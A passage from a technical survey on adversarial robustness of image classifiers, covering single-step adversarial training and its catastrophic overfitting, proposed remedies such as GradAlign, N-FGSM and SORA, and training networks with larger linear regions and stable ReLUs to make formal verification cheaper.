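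These penalties no longer produce the most robust networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and any stronger known attack, listed 99 CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 in April 2026. LLR was 69th and CURE 87th. The leading network had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Much of the gap between it and LLR comes from extra training data and network size. The best entries trained only on CIFAR-10's own images reach about 58% robust accuracy, about 5 points above LLR.

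The leading network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images with ten steps of PGD, the TRADES loss and SiLU activations. The TRADES loss penalises the change in the network's predictions under attack, which is close to penalising the left side of the inequality directly. Their recipe has no separate penalty on curvature or γ. With ten-step attacks, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and the full run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

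Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many such runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. In a small test, people also labeled about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed some images so much that their original labels no longer fit.

Scale has brought similar gains on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a model with one billion parameters, adversarially trained on a dataset of one billion images. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 4/255. LLR had reached 47.0% at the same size under a weaker test.

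## Single-step adversarial training and its sudden collapse

Training the most robust networks takes about ten attack steps per weight update, so each update uses roughly ten times as much compute as an ordinary one. FGSM training needs only one attack step and uses about twice as much compute as ordinary training.

The saving is worth having only if one step finds a perturbation nearly as harmful as the worst one. The linear prediction that FGSM maximises reaches at most L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁ in the box. If γ is again the largest gap between the loss and this prediction, then

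worst loss in the box ≤ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁ + γ,

loss at the FGSM point ≥ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁ − γ.

FGSM therefore falls short of the worst loss by at most 2γ. If the loss is linear over the box, γ is zero and FGSM is exact. If γ is large, the loss at the FGSM point may be far below the worst loss.

Training adds a further problem, because it lowers the loss only at the points that FGSM picks. It can do this by making the network robust to every perturbation in the box, or by bending the loss surface until the gradient at x leads to a harmless corner while the loss stays high elsewhere. The training loss is low in both cases.

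### Random starts

Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training as useless against PGD when Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found a small change that seemed to rescue it. They took the idea from "free" adversarial training, a method that uses one backward pass for both the attack and the weight update and carries the perturbation over from one batch of images to the next. An old perturbation has little to do with new images, so they suspected that it helped simply because it wasn't zero. Their version works as follows:

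1. Start from a random change η, with each coordinate drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at x + η and move every coordinate by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip the total change in each coordinate to between −ε and ε.
4. Update the weights on the result.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

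| Start and step size α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation, 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random, 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random, 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random, 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The single-step run with step size 10/255 took 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD. Earlier work had reported 83 hours for seven-step PGD, on a different network. Most of the reduction from 83 hours to 12 minutes therefore comes from a shorter learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic, which speed up PGD just as much. Using one step instead of seven makes training about six times faster but lowers robust accuracy by more than four points.

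Wong and colleagues called the failure in the two rows with no robust accuracy catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack used in training. They suggested that a zero start and a very large step both confine the training perturbations to the boundary of the box, and that the network overfits to this narrow set.

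A random start delays the collapse but does not remove its cause. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a network trained without random starts but with a few batches of PGD training after each collapse. That network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, whereas training with random starts alone collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. The paper concludes that random starts help a network recover from a collapse but do not prevent one.

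### Why a random start helps

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts raise the largest budget at which FGSM training works on CIFAR-10 only from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. They also tested whether the variety of perturbations is what matters, by running ten-step PGD training with every perturbation pushed out to a corner of the box, where FGSM perturbations lie. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners does no harm if the attack finds the right corner.

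Their own explanation was that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Clipping removes part of the step wherever the noise and the gradient point the same way. For an input with n coordinates, they proved that the average l2 length is at most

√n · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) ).

A plain FGSM perturbation has length √n · ε. With a random start, the length is at most 0.82 of that for a step of ε and 0.89 for a step of 1.25ε. A step of 2ε gives the full length, and Wong and colleagues saw the collapse return at that step size. The linear prediction is usually more accurate over shorter distances, even when the largest change per pixel stays the same, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed this on ResNet-18s.

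If random starts help by shortening the perturbation, FGSM should work without randomness once the step is small enough. In a test of this, plain FGSM used steps of 7/255, about the average size that a random start produces, and training was stopped before any collapse. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with random starts and 36.35% with full steps. The drawback is that training with smaller steps never covers the whole perturbation budget, which matters more as the budget grows.

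### The collapse at epoch 23

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then followed one ResNet-18 through plain FGSM training at 8/255, evaluating it on test images. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM. A single step was therefore finding nearly the worst perturbation, as it should when the loss is close to linear. Three measurements then changed together within one epoch.

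| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An alignment of 0.05 means that the gradient at an image is almost perpendicular to the gradient at a random point in the box, so it gives almost no information about the rest of the box. After the collapse, the network classified FGSM examples about as accurately as clean images, so training on them was in effect training on clean images.

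The same collapse happened around epoch 6 in a much smaller network, with one layer of four 3×3 filters, trained at 10/255. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and its weights kept growing while those of the others did not. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 back to its pre-collapse value of 0.71.

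A formula for a network with a single filter shows how this can happen. The gradient depends on which image patches switch the filter on, and for patches of equal weight the cosine is

(share on in both images) / √( share on in the clean image × share on in the noisy image ).

On a clean image, the Laplace filter's output was negative nearly everywhere, so most patches were off. A little random noise pushed nearly half of them above zero. For example, if 2% of patches are on in the clean image, 50% are on in the noisy one, and half of the 2% stay on, the cosine between the two activation patterns is 0.01 / √(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1. The noise barely changed the other filters' outputs.

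Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks, so the small network shows a possible mechanism but does not establish it for larger ones. They also proved that a wide single-layer network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, and they measured 0.85 for a ResNet-18 at the start of training. This initial alignment is why FGSM training works at first.

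### GradAlign

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on the loss of alignment to the FGSM training loss:

L(x + δ_FGSM) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ],

where η is a random point in the box and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike CURE's penalty, it ignores the length of the gradients, and unlike LLR's it needs no search. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, without stopping training early.

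| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every run at both budgets, and in longer runs of up to 200 epochs. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower, as it is for most networks, at 44.54% for 8/255 and 20.56% for 16/255.

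The GradAlign penalty makes training about three times as slow as FGSM training, because the weight update has to differentiate through the gradient itself. The slowdown is hard to justify at 8/255, where two-step PGD was slightly more robust than GradAlign and takes only three forward and backward passes per update, compared with two for FGSM. Qin and colleagues had found that two-step training collapsed completely at this budget, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the difference to the learning-rate schedule and the choice of attack steps. At 16/255 GradAlign is worth the extra computation, since two-step PGD collapsed in some runs.

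Other penalties that stabilize the gradient also worked when combined with FGSM training. CURE reached a robust accuracy of 47.25% at 8/255 and 25.38% at 16/255. Penalizing the gradient's length gave 46.69% at 8/255 but only 13.64% at 16/255, with wide variation between runs. Keeping the gradient small at the image evidently does less to prevent the collapse than keeping it stable.

The collapse is less consistent on ImageNet. Plain FGSM training of a ResNet-50 did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign gave no improvement. At 6/255, FGSM training with random starts collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM training kept 20.6% robust accuracy, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. These were single runs.

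### Cheaper ways to keep the loss linear

#### Noise

Two papers from 2022 replaced the GradAlign penalty with random noise. In *Make Some Noise*, De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) treated the noise as a change to the training image and not as part of the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε per coordinate, takes a full FGSM step of ε from the noisy image, and does not clip the result to the box around the clean image. They found that when the noise is strong, clipping removes much of the FGSM step and leaves something closer to pure noise. N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a third of the computation.

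Shortening the perturbation can prevent the collapse, but N-FGSM prevented it with longer perturbations, which is evidence against the idea that random starts help only by shortening them. If the noise and the step are independent, the average squared change per coordinate is 4ε²/3 + ε², which makes an N-FGSM perturbation about 1.5 times as long as a plain FGSM one. The loss surfaces of N-FGSM networks looked as smooth as those of GradAlign networks, so de Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise makes the loss more linear indirectly.

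Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at nearly the same method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the network's outputs for two attacked images, one built from the clean image and one from a noisy copy, which halved the training time. They then dropped the alignment and trained only on the attacked noisy copy. This gave robust accuracy under PGD of 48.16% at 8/255 and 29.40% at 16/255, slightly above GradAlign. Other augmentations, such as cutting out patches or blending two images, left robust accuracy at zero at 16/255, so the benefit doesn't come from more varied training data in general.

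#### ELLE

In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept an explicit penalty but avoided differentiating through a gradient. Their method, ELLE, penalises the local linearity error that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used to compare Swin Transformers. Computing this error takes only extra evaluations of the loss at random points in the box. A variant, ELLE-A, adjusts the strength of the penalty during training.

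Random points test linearity in random directions, where networks tend to be smoothest, so ELLE's penalty may miss bends along the attack direction. Its results also vary a lot between runs. In one 2026 benchmark, its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, so at least one run must have collapsed.

#### The quadratic upper bound

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, left the attack alone and changed the loss that the network minimises afterwards. Let z be the logits for the clean image, z′ the logits for the attacked one, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature is never more than ½, so

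L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z) · g + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

They used the right-hand side as the training loss. Its first term rewards accuracy on clean images, its second is close to the change in loss predicted from the input gradient, and its third penalises any change in the logits, even a harmless one. The gradient g is the predicted probabilities minus the correct label, so computing it takes no extra backward pass.

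You and Lee retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several methods, with and without the bound. They trained at 8/255 for 100 epochs and kept the most robust checkpoint. The robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Hours | Robust accuracy with the bound | Hours with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 43.34% | 0.86 | 38.48% | 1.16 |
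| ELLE-A | 43.52% | 0.97 | 45.51% | 1.21 |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 0.58 | 47.00% | 0.70 |
| GradAlign | 45.75% | 3.02 | 47.33% | 3.27 |
| Ten-step PGD | 48.33% | 2.34 | 49.91% | 2.64 |

N-FGSM with the bound came within 1.4 points of ten-step PGD in under a third of the time. GradAlign took longer than the ten-step training it is meant to replace. These training times are only a rough guide, because those of N-FGSM and FGSM with random starts differ by half even though the two methods do almost the same work per update.

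The exception is FGSM with random starts, which lost nearly five points of robust accuracy and 13 points of clean accuracy. The bound limits the loss only at the perturbation the attack found. If the attack is poor, the loss elsewhere in the box can be much higher than the bound. You and Lee offer a similar reason, that the bound smooths the loss around misleading examples.

#### SORA

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes. A network trained at 8/255 resisted steps of 6/255 but failed badly at 2/255. It had learned to handle little besides perturbations of about the size it saw in training, a problem they call epsilon overfitting.

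They measure linearity with PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient at the randomly shifted image, which the attack computes anyway, and the gradient at the adversarial example, which the weight update nearly computes. It adds almost nothing to the cost. Their method, SORA, sets the step size from a related ratio v, the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the end of the step divided by the slope at its start. Under a quadratic model of the loss, the best step size is

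α* = 0.02 / (1 − v),

with an upper limit of 2ε. If v stays above about 0.68 at 8/255, SORA uses the full 16/255. If the slope has dropped to zero by the end of the step, α* is about 5/255. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*. SORA takes v as a running average over earlier batches, so the estimate always lags slightly behind the network.

On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the maximum step except in a few early batches. Adjusting the step mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, where N-FGSM had only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack and SORA had 35.54%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, N-FGSM had 15.52% and SORA had 18.56%. N-FGSM's failure on PathMNIST suggests that a remedy tuned on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other datasets.

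Removing parts of SORA gave mixed evidence about epsilon overfitting. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step size lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation between pixels lowered it only to 45.35%. Avoiding steps that are too long for the curvature of the loss seems to matter far more than varying them.

### The weight-drift account

All these remedies change the attack or the loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked instead at how the weights move. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. After each batch, the new average is 99.95% of the old average plus 0.05% of the current weights.

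The collapse happened between two of these checkpoints. Accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

Some of that resilience is just delay, since 300 batches of new weights make up only 14% of the average. But in 11 other CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and didn't collapse within 100 epochs in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

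Pan then moved the network in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way. On the lines drawn after the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

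That conclusion seems too strong. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing, which trains the network towards targets that give some probability to the wrong classes. With a smoothing of 0.4, a perfect network has a loss of about 1.4, and one that gives every class equal probability has a loss of about 2.3. If Pan's figures include the smoothing, a change of 7.5% could be about a sixth of the gap between those two losses. The lines also start from averaged weights, which usually fit better than the current ones, so the comparison may miss an improvement over the weights just before the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw accuracy under FGSM double during the collapse, which normally means a much lower loss on the training attack.

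Pan's remedy was to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. This failed for plain FGSM training, which ended at 38.34% under AutoAttack, about what the averaged weights reach without resets. Pan attributes the failure to a persistent bias in the drift of plain FGSM training, which shifts the average too. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the loss exerts no force, because the training loss is the obvious candidate for the source of a steady push towards collapse.

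The resets helped only when combined with a different training method that penalises the difference between the logits for clean and attacked images. This combination reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs. The next best fast method in the same comparison reached 50.10%, and two others, N-FGSM and GradAlign, reached about 48%. Ten-step PGD with averaged weights reached 50.49%. A run of the combination took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD.

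Most of the 50.45% comes from the underlying method, which reached about 50.7% in two of four runs without resets and collapsed in the other two. With resets enabled, all four runs survived, but a reset occurred in only one. One of the other three used the same random seed as a run that had collapsed without resets enabled, so something else, perhaps different random draws, must explain that difference. Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

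The clearest evidence for the resets comes from two runs that were identical up to epoch 18. With a threshold of 8 points, the reset came in time and the network finished at 50.61%. With 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the network finished at 7.94%.

### Cause, symptom or early warning

By the inequality at the start of this section, FGSM can miss the worst loss by at most 2γ, so a network that resists FGSM but fails under PGD must have a strongly nonlinear loss around its images. The collapse therefore includes a breakdown of local linearity. The remaining questions are whether this breakdown comes first and whether preventing it is enough to avoid the collapse.

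Preventing the loss of local linearity seems to be enough to prevent the collapse. GradAlign acts only on the angle between gradients, and networks trained with it did not collapse even at 32/255, where accuracy was too low for practical use. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) also reports that high local linearity may be sufficient, but that it was not necessary in experiments on a simple network. This is consistent with the inequality, because a gradient can turn a good deal between random points while the FGSM step still produces an effective attack. Alignment also declined slowly during FGSM training on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, without any collapse.

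In finer measurements, the loss of linearity comes before the loss of robustness, so it can't be a mere after-effect. Pan found that the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and that accuracy under PGD fell only after that. Teymourian and colleagues saw PertAlign and gradient alignment start to drop at batch 3,775 of an FGSM run, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The two intervals may differ in length because the training schedules differed, and Pan also smoothed the curves, which stretches a sudden drop.

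The loss of local linearity comes before the collapse, but a change in the weights must cause both. In the four-filter network, that change was the growth of one filter. In Pan's ResNet-18 it was spread out, and restoring the fifth of the weight tensors that had changed most raised PGD accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. The weight change and the loss of linearity therefore seem to be two descriptions of one process, and neither explains why FGSM training leads to it. The simplest explanation is that the training loss allows it from the start, because a curved loss surface lowers the loss at the FGSM point just as effectively as real robustness does.

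Some images also fail earlier than others during the collapse. Pan found that 16% of the images the network had classified robustly failed at least 100 batches before the typical image, and that the images that failed early had smaller margins when clean, with a median of 1.02 against 1.62. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network.

A decline of 200 to 300 batches gives little warning. CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches per epoch at the common batch size of 128, so a check once per epoch can miss the decline. Pan's resets depend on such a check, so they act after robustness has begun to fall. SORA comes closer to using the warning because its step shrinks as the slope along the attack weakens, though with a lag of some batches.

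## Large linear regions and stable neurons for cheaper verification

Accuracy under attack can overstate robustness, so formal verification tries to prove that a network is robust to every change within the perturbation budget. The proof would be easy if all these changes lay in one linear region. Ordinary training produces regions far smaller than that, so several groups have trained networks to have larger regions, or at least fewer neurons that can switch on or off within the budget.

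### What a verifier has to prove

For an image x with correct class y, a verifier looks for the smallest lead that the correct class can have over each rival class k:

lead(k) = min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ f_y(x + δ) − f_k(x + δ) ].

A verifier proves that no allowed change to an image can alter the predicted class by showing that this class scores higher than every rival under all such changes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier completes this proof, usually within a limit of two to ten minutes per image. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

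The ReLUs make the proof hard. For each one, the verifier calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its input z that hold over the whole box of allowed changes. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and passes z through. If u is at most 0, it is always off and outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the proof has to cover both states. With U unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵁ combinations, each with its own affine function to check.

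Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, found that 16.7% of the neurons in CNN-B, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, were unstable at a perturbation radius of 2/255. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) counts 16,634 ReLUs in this architecture, so about 2,800 neurons were unstable. The number of on/off combinations of these neurons has more than 800 digits.

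The two-neuron network f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) is much easier to verify. Around the point (1, 0.4), with an l∞ budget of 0.25, the first neuron's input stays between 0.1 and 1.1, so that neuron is stable. The second neuron's input ranges from −0.35 to 0.15, so that neuron is unstable, which leaves two cases to check.

Interval arithmetic takes the least computation of any way to calculate l and u. It computes lower and upper bounds layer by layer, treating the inputs of each neuron as if they could vary independently, so the bounds get looser with depth. For example, in the altered network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5), with the same budget, the first term is at least 0.1 and the second is at least 0, so interval arithmetic gives a minimum of 0.1. The true minimum is 0.25, because the first term falls to 0.1 only when x₂ is 0.65, where the second term is 0.45.

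### Relaxing and splitting unstable neurons

A verifier can avoid splitting an unstable neuron into two cases by allowing its output y to take any value that satisfies three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU and also some points that the ReLU can't produce. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −ul/(u − l), which is 0.105 for the unstable neuron above. This maximum error is small if the neuron's input barely crosses zero and large if it ranges widely on both sides of zero.

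When triangles replace all the unstable neurons, finding the smallest lead is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The result is never higher than the true smallest lead, so a positive result proves the image is robust, while a negative one leaves it undecided.

To be exact, a verifier can add a variable a for each unstable neuron, equal to 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and replace the third inequality with two others:

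y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

This turns the problem into a mixed-integer program, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. If a can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the two limits on y are equal when a = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives the triangle again.

The fastest exact verifiers use branch and bound. They start with the relaxation, and if it gives a negative bound, they split one unstable neuron into its on and off cases and calculate a new bound for each. They discard every case with a positive bound and keep splitting the rest. This usually avoids checking most of the 2ᵁ combinations.

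Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, on an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs at a perturbation budget of 0.026. It certified 33% of the images with a limit of 10 seconds per image and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Attacks succeeded on about 10%, which left about half of the images undecided. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained to be easy to verify, the same program decided every image at 8/255 in about two seconds each. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, and the training matters more. However, the training that made the CIFAR-10 network easy to verify also lowered its accuracy on clean images, to only 29%.

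### A certified radius from one linear region

Croce and colleagues found a certificate that needs no search at all. It uses two distances from the image x: d_B, to the edge of its linear region, and d_D, to the decision boundary of the local affine function. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, by the following argument:

1. No neuron switches within a distance d_B of x, so the network is one affine function there.
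2. An affine function changes its predicted class only at its own decision boundary, which is at least d_D away.
3. The class therefore can't change at any distance below both d_B and d_D.
4. If d_D is the smaller one, the nearest point of the local decision boundary lies inside the region, where the local function and the network agree. The network's class really does change there, so the radius is exact.

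In the two-neuron network, the certified l2 radius at (1, 0.4) is 0.1, while the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.313. Croce and colleagues can improve such bounds by also checking neighbouring regions. Here it is enough to check the region beyond the line x₂ = 0.5, where the local decision boundary is 0.313 from the point and the next region edge is 0.424 away. The certified radius therefore rises to the exact value of 0.313.

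The certificate is of little use for ordinary networks, because d_B is tiny. Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss that pushes both distances outwards:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

The penalty stops once an image is at least γ_B from the edges of its linear region and γ_D from the decision boundaries. The distance d_D is negative for a misclassified image, so the penalty also pushes the image towards the correct side. In practice the penalty averages over several of the nearest edges and boundaries, and over fewer as training goes on.

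Both parts of the penalty are necessary. On Fashion-MNIST, a fully connected network with ten hidden layers had an average certified l2 radius of 0.68 with the full penalty and 0.13 with the decision-boundary part alone. The smallest perturbations an attack found were almost the same size, 1.18 and 1.15 respectively. Pushing only the decision boundary away evidently leaves many neurons close to switching, so the proof fails even though the network is about as hard to attack.

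The next table shows results on the first 1,000 test images for small networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The third method, by Wong and Kolter, trains directly on a convex relaxation of the network. Croce and colleagues counted an image as certified if either that relaxation or a mixed-integer solver with a two-minute limit could prove it safe.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1: clean | Under attack | Certified | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Under attack | Certified |
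|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 26.0% | 0% | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.2% | 97.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Convex relaxation | 98.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 61.1% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Region penalty plus adversarial | 98.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |

On MNIST, networks trained with adversarial training alone were as robust under attack as those trained with the region penalty, but the verifiers could not certify any images for them. With the penalty, the verifiers could certify every image that survived the attack, and clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by over eight points, and Wong and Kolter's method certified more images with a less accurate network.

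The penalty also shortened verification. The mixed-integer solver took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 MNIST images for an ordinary network, and between 35 and 79 minutes for networks trained with the penalty. The solver had a two-minute limit per image, so it must have run out of time on nearly every image for the ordinary network, and the penalty probably saves more time than these figures show.

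The certificate was rarely exact. The main exception was a one-layer network on German traffic signs, where, with the penalty, it was exact for 99.97% of test images. The figure was 11% on Fashion-MNIST and at most 0.09% for any convolutional network. Croce and colleagues used the traffic-sign network to check the Carlini-Wagner attack, one of the strongest l2 attacks at the time, against the exact distances they knew for 12,596 images. On 18.5% of the test images, the attack's perturbation was at least 10% longer than necessary.

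### Enlarging regions to stabilise gradients

Lee and colleagues enlarged linear regions for a different purpose. People often explain a network's prediction by its input gradient, and the explanation is unreliable if the gradient changes completely a tiny distance away. Maximising the l2 distance to the nearest edge directly gave a loss that was hard to optimise, so they replaced it with a smoother one, averaged over all neurons:

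‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|).

The second term pushes each neuron's input at least 1 away from zero. Once the input is that far from zero, the distance to the neuron's switching surface is at least 1/‖∇z‖, so shrinking the gradient enlarges the region. The two terms resemble those of a support vector machine, with the neuron's switching surface in place of the decision boundary.

Computing the loss requires the gradient of every neuron, which would normally take one backward pass per neuron. Lee and colleagues avoid this by building a linear copy of the network with the on/off states fixed at x. They then compute all the gradients with forward passes through this copy, using one input per coordinate plus an all-zero input. On MNIST, this was about 12 times faster than using backward passes. Sampling only three coordinates cut training time to about twice that of ordinary training.

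On MNIST, the median distance to the edge of the linear region rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy unchanged at 98%, and to 0.030 when accuracy was allowed to fall to 97%. Both distances are still far below the usual MNIST perturbation budgets, which start at about 0.1. Some regions grew large enough to contain several test images. At 97% accuracy, some contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7.

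For colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, calculating the exact distances took too much computation, so Lee and colleagues searched near each image for the largest change in the gradient. Training an 18-layer network with their loss reduced the median change by about 6% without reducing accuracy. They did not test whether any of these networks resisted attacks better.

### Training for stable neurons

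A network can be verified without being exactly locally linear, as long as it has few enough unstable neurons to split. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, give the example of a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, which is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

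The first step was to make the weights sparser, which leaves fewer variables in the linear programs. For an adversarially trained network, the verifier certified only 19% of MNIST images at a perturbation budget of 0.1, with a one-hour limit per image. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights during training and deleting the smallest weights raised this to 89%, with a two-minute limit. The 19% figure comes from only 100 images, but the gap is too large to be explained by the small sample.

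They then added a penalty for unstable neurons. The natural choice is sign(u) · sign(l), which is 1 for a stable neuron and −1 for an unstable one, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They used a smooth version instead, the ReLU-stability loss:

−tanh(1 + u·l).

A neuron with bounds of 1 and 3 contributes −0.999 to the loss, and one with bounds of −3 and 1 contributes 0.96. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which overestimates the number of unstable neurons, so the loss penalises every unstable neuron and some stable ones.

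On MNIST, the loss made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered test accuracy by less than half a point. A stronger penalty left only 16% as many unstable neurons and made verification 65 times faster, at a cost of one point of accuracy. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, and the price was higher:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, without the loss | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% |
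| 2/255, with the loss | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
| 8/255, without the loss | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| 8/255, with the loss | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the loss nearly tripled certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. The network also became less robust under PGD, so the gain in certified accuracy came from faster proofs. At 2/255, the loss barely improved certified accuracy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons.

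Larger networks remained hard to certify even when trained with the ReLU-stability loss. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, a network with more and wider layers had higher accuracy under PGD than the small one (93.25% against 92.05%) but much lower certified accuracy (59.60% against 80.68%). On the same small MNIST architecture at a budget of 0.1, the regularizer of Croce and colleagues gave higher certified accuracy than the ReLU-stability loss (96.4% against 94.3%), possibly because it also pushes the decision boundary away from the training points. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two methods had about the same certified accuracy, but clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher with the regularizer.

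### Replacing unstable neurons with linear ones

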